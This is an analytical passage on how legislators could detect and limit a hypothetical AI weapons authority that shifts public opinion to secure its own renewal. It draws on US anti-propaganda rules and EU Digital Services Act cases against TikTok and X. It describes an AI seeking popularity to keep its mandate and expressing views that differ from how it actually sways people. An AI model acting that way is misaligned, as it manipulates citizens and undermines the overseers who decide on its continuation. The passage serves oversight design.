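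### Better estimates and what they cost

If the designers plan early enough, they can reduce the errors by introducing the authority region by region, in an order chosen by lottery. Suppose it begins in ten of a country's twenty regions and reaches the other ten four years later. If regional opinion would otherwise typically vary by 3 points over that time, the difference between the two halves of the country is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, compared with 8 for the national forecast.

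The late regions also let researchers study people who have never lived under the authority. Once the authority covers the whole country, researchers can study only what happens when its influence stops, as in the quitting trials Felton describes. He suggests that trials on whole groups could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI.

The drawback is that half the country goes without the ban for four years. Like any regional comparison, it also misses effects that reach every region, and it doesn't measure what happens after the fourth year.

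Independent surveys that begin before the authority starts work would show how much opinion moves by itself, but a precise estimate takes many years. If the four yearly changes from five annual surveys suggest a typical change of 2 points, and opinion has no trend, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. With 21 surveys, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 2.9. A legislature that creates an authority soon after an attack won't wait 20 years, so the surveys would need to start long before anyone proposes one. Regular surveys are cheap by government standards, but they can't measure approval of an institution that doesn't exist yet, and people may not answer them honestly.

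Several teams could also forecast the comparison society with different models. If each team's error has a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors are independent, the average of five forecasts has a standard error of 1.8 points. If half the variance comes from mistakes that all the teams share, the standard error is 3.1 points, and adding more teams can't bring it below 2.8.

The teams are likely to make the same mistakes if they simulate citizens with language models. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies expressed largely similar opinions on contested topics and shifted people's posts in similar directions, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same internet text. The designers should therefore want teams that use different kinds of evidence. Felton makes a similar recommendation for social media, where he thinks researchers may learn most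 by combining several imperfect sources. If a regional comparison, a long series of surveys and a study of the authority's messages all give similar results, no single flaw is likely to explain them. Using several teams means paying several sets of salaries, and very often the teams will disagree and the legislature will have to interpret the disagreement.

The teams could report that disagreement as a range. If they put the induced shift between −1 and 11 points, a single figure of 5 would suggest more confidence than they have. But anyone acting on the range has to know which end to use. An alarm could use the upper end, because an investigation does little harm, while a decision to dismiss the authority could use the lower end. The legislature should settle this in advance, since the authority's supporters will otherwise quote −1 and its opponents 11. A wide range sets off more alarms,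 and it still doesn't account for mistakes that all the teams made.

### Rules that need no estimate

A legislature can also restrict what the authority does, so that inspectors have to establish only what it did, not how many people it persuaded. The simplest rule bars it from campaigning, so it could not buy advertising, endorse candidates or pay others to praise it.

The United States has had a rule of this kind since 1951. Its annual spending laws forbid federal agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress hasn't authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interprets the ban as covering self-praise, purely partisan material and messages that conceal their official origin. An agency may still defend its policies under its own name.

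In 2014, while the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing a disputed rule on which waters federal law protects, it wrote a message supporting its own work. A service called Thunderclap posted the message at the same moment from the social media accounts of people who had signed up. It reached an estimated 1.8 million people, who could not tell from the posts that the agency had written it. In December 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded from the message and the way it spread that this was covert propaganda. GAO did not estimate whether anyone had changed their mind. By then the agency had already issued the rule, and it rejected GAO's finding.

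GAO can't force an agency to accept its conclusions. In 2004 it objected to government-made videos that television stations could broadcast as ordinary news about Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The Justice Department disagreed, and in 2005 told agencies that GAO's view didn't bind them. The American rule gives outsiders a clear standard, but enforcement comes late and depends on whether someone with power agrees.

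A limit on channels would act earlier. The legislature could let the authority communicate only through a public register, published by a separate office, with one entry per closure in a fixed format and the same text for everyone. The authority then couldn't send private messages to wavering voters or run a chatbot that discusses its own record. However, it also couldn't correct a false rumour quickly, and it might receive fewer tip-offs. It could still influence people through its choice of work, for example by saving a spectacular raid for the week before a renewal vote. Publishing closures in quarterly batches would weaken that tactic, though neighbours and reporters would notice a raid anyway.

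Auditors should check the authority's messages rather than rely on the views it expresses when asked. Across the language models and topics that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, the opinion a model expressed correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction in which it pushed people's posts. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but tended to make people's posts less favourable.

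Periodic renewal by vote doesn't require an estimate of opinion either, because opponents can remove the authority without proving manipulation. The drawback is that enforcement may lapse after a lost vote. Renewal also gives the authority its motive to seek popularity, although path-specific objectives could leave the vote out of its training score.

A quiet period before each vote would make renewal a better check. If the authority's messages fade as quickly as the chatbots' arguments did, six months of silence would remove most of the benefit of a last-minute campaign. But it would do little about opinions formed over decades, or about a friendly newspaper that kept campaigning.

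### Europe's rules for large platforms

The European Union already requires some private companies to consider their influence on politics. The relevant duties in its Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union (10% of its population). Each company must assess the risks from its service, including harm to civic discourse and elections, every year and before launching a feature likely to affect those risks (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them and publish its assessment, along with a report by independent auditors.

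The Act doesn't make companies estimate how far they have shifted anyone's opinion, and the published assessments don't appear to include such estimates. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the European civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD, examined the assessments that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025. The companies listed many measures but gave no starting figures, no comparison with what would have happened otherwise and no measurable results. The review rated Meta "very weak" and the other four "weak" on whether outsiders could judge if the measures worked. No company scored better than "limited", the middle of five grades, on any of its four questions.

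Liberties and EPD campaign on these issues, and the grades are their own judgement, but anyone can check whether a report contains figures. The two groups also found that companies mostly blamed outsiders who misuse a platform, such as foreign governments and people who spread disinformation, and said much less about how their own ranking systems affect what people see. If the weapons authority wrote its assessment this way, it would describe hostile campaigns against its inspectors and leave out its own announcements.

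The Board's July 2026 report has a similar emphasis. Its examples of election risks include false voting dates, intimidation of voters and foreign interference. It adds that recommender systems can increase other risks by favouring whatever holds people's attention. The report describes the risks qualitatively and does not judge whether any company complies with the law. It also warns that measures against political risks must respect free expression, including lawful but controversial speech. That restriction matters less for an AI authority, which has no obvious right to free speech and could operate under tighter limits than a platform that citizens use to speak.

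Enforcement on elections has been slow. In November 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and the country's Constitutional Court later annulled the result. On 17 December the European Commission opened a case against TikTok. The case was still undecided in October 2026, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. The Commission is examining TikTok's recommender, its defences against coordinated manipulation, its policy on political advertising and whether it took enough account of Romania's language and regions. The digital-rights group EFF notes that TikTok's own risk assessment devotes eight pages to elections and civic discourse.

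*TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, by Dumitrescu, reports that a Commission spokesman told journalists an election result should reflect the choice of the citizens alone. To show that TikTok had changed the result, the Commission would need to know how Romanians would have voted without it. But the case is about whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks, which the Commission can judge from documents and the design of the service. Even so, the investigation has taken almost two years, or about half a term for the weapons authority.

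The Commission has moved further on mental health. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announced a provisional finding that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026), officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had named some of these problems in its own assessments, but the investigators thought it had not analysed them properly.

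Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) reports that when journalists asked how rabbit holes might contribute to radicalisation, an official said the Commission's case against TikTok focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. The article also reports that TikTok rejects the accusations and has not yet paid a fine under the Act, although this was the fifth time the Commission had accused it of breaking EU rules.

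The Commission has a design rule in mind. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. The Commission believes viewing time currently counts for more than the "not interested" button. Engineers could make these changes without knowing how far anyone's preferences had shifted.

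The Act also obliges TikTok to offer a feed that isn't personalised, but the people who use it may not be a good comparison group. Világgazdaság reports that only 0.2% of users choose it, and those who do probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

X is also under investigation. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case about X's AI system, Grok, and extended an older one about X's recommender, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year* reports that X had already received the first fine under the Act. That fine, €120 million in December 2025, concerned X's verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its effect on elections.

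Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would cover the influence they studied, in which an AI tool nudges millions of posts in one direction. The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its makers intend it to influence votes, but a tool for improving posts has no such stated purpose. A similar law would not cover a weapons authority whose warnings raised its support only as a by-product. Tsirtsis and colleagues add that the AI Act might apply if research established that the design of such a tool changes opinions or votes, but establishing this would require an estimate of the tool's effect.
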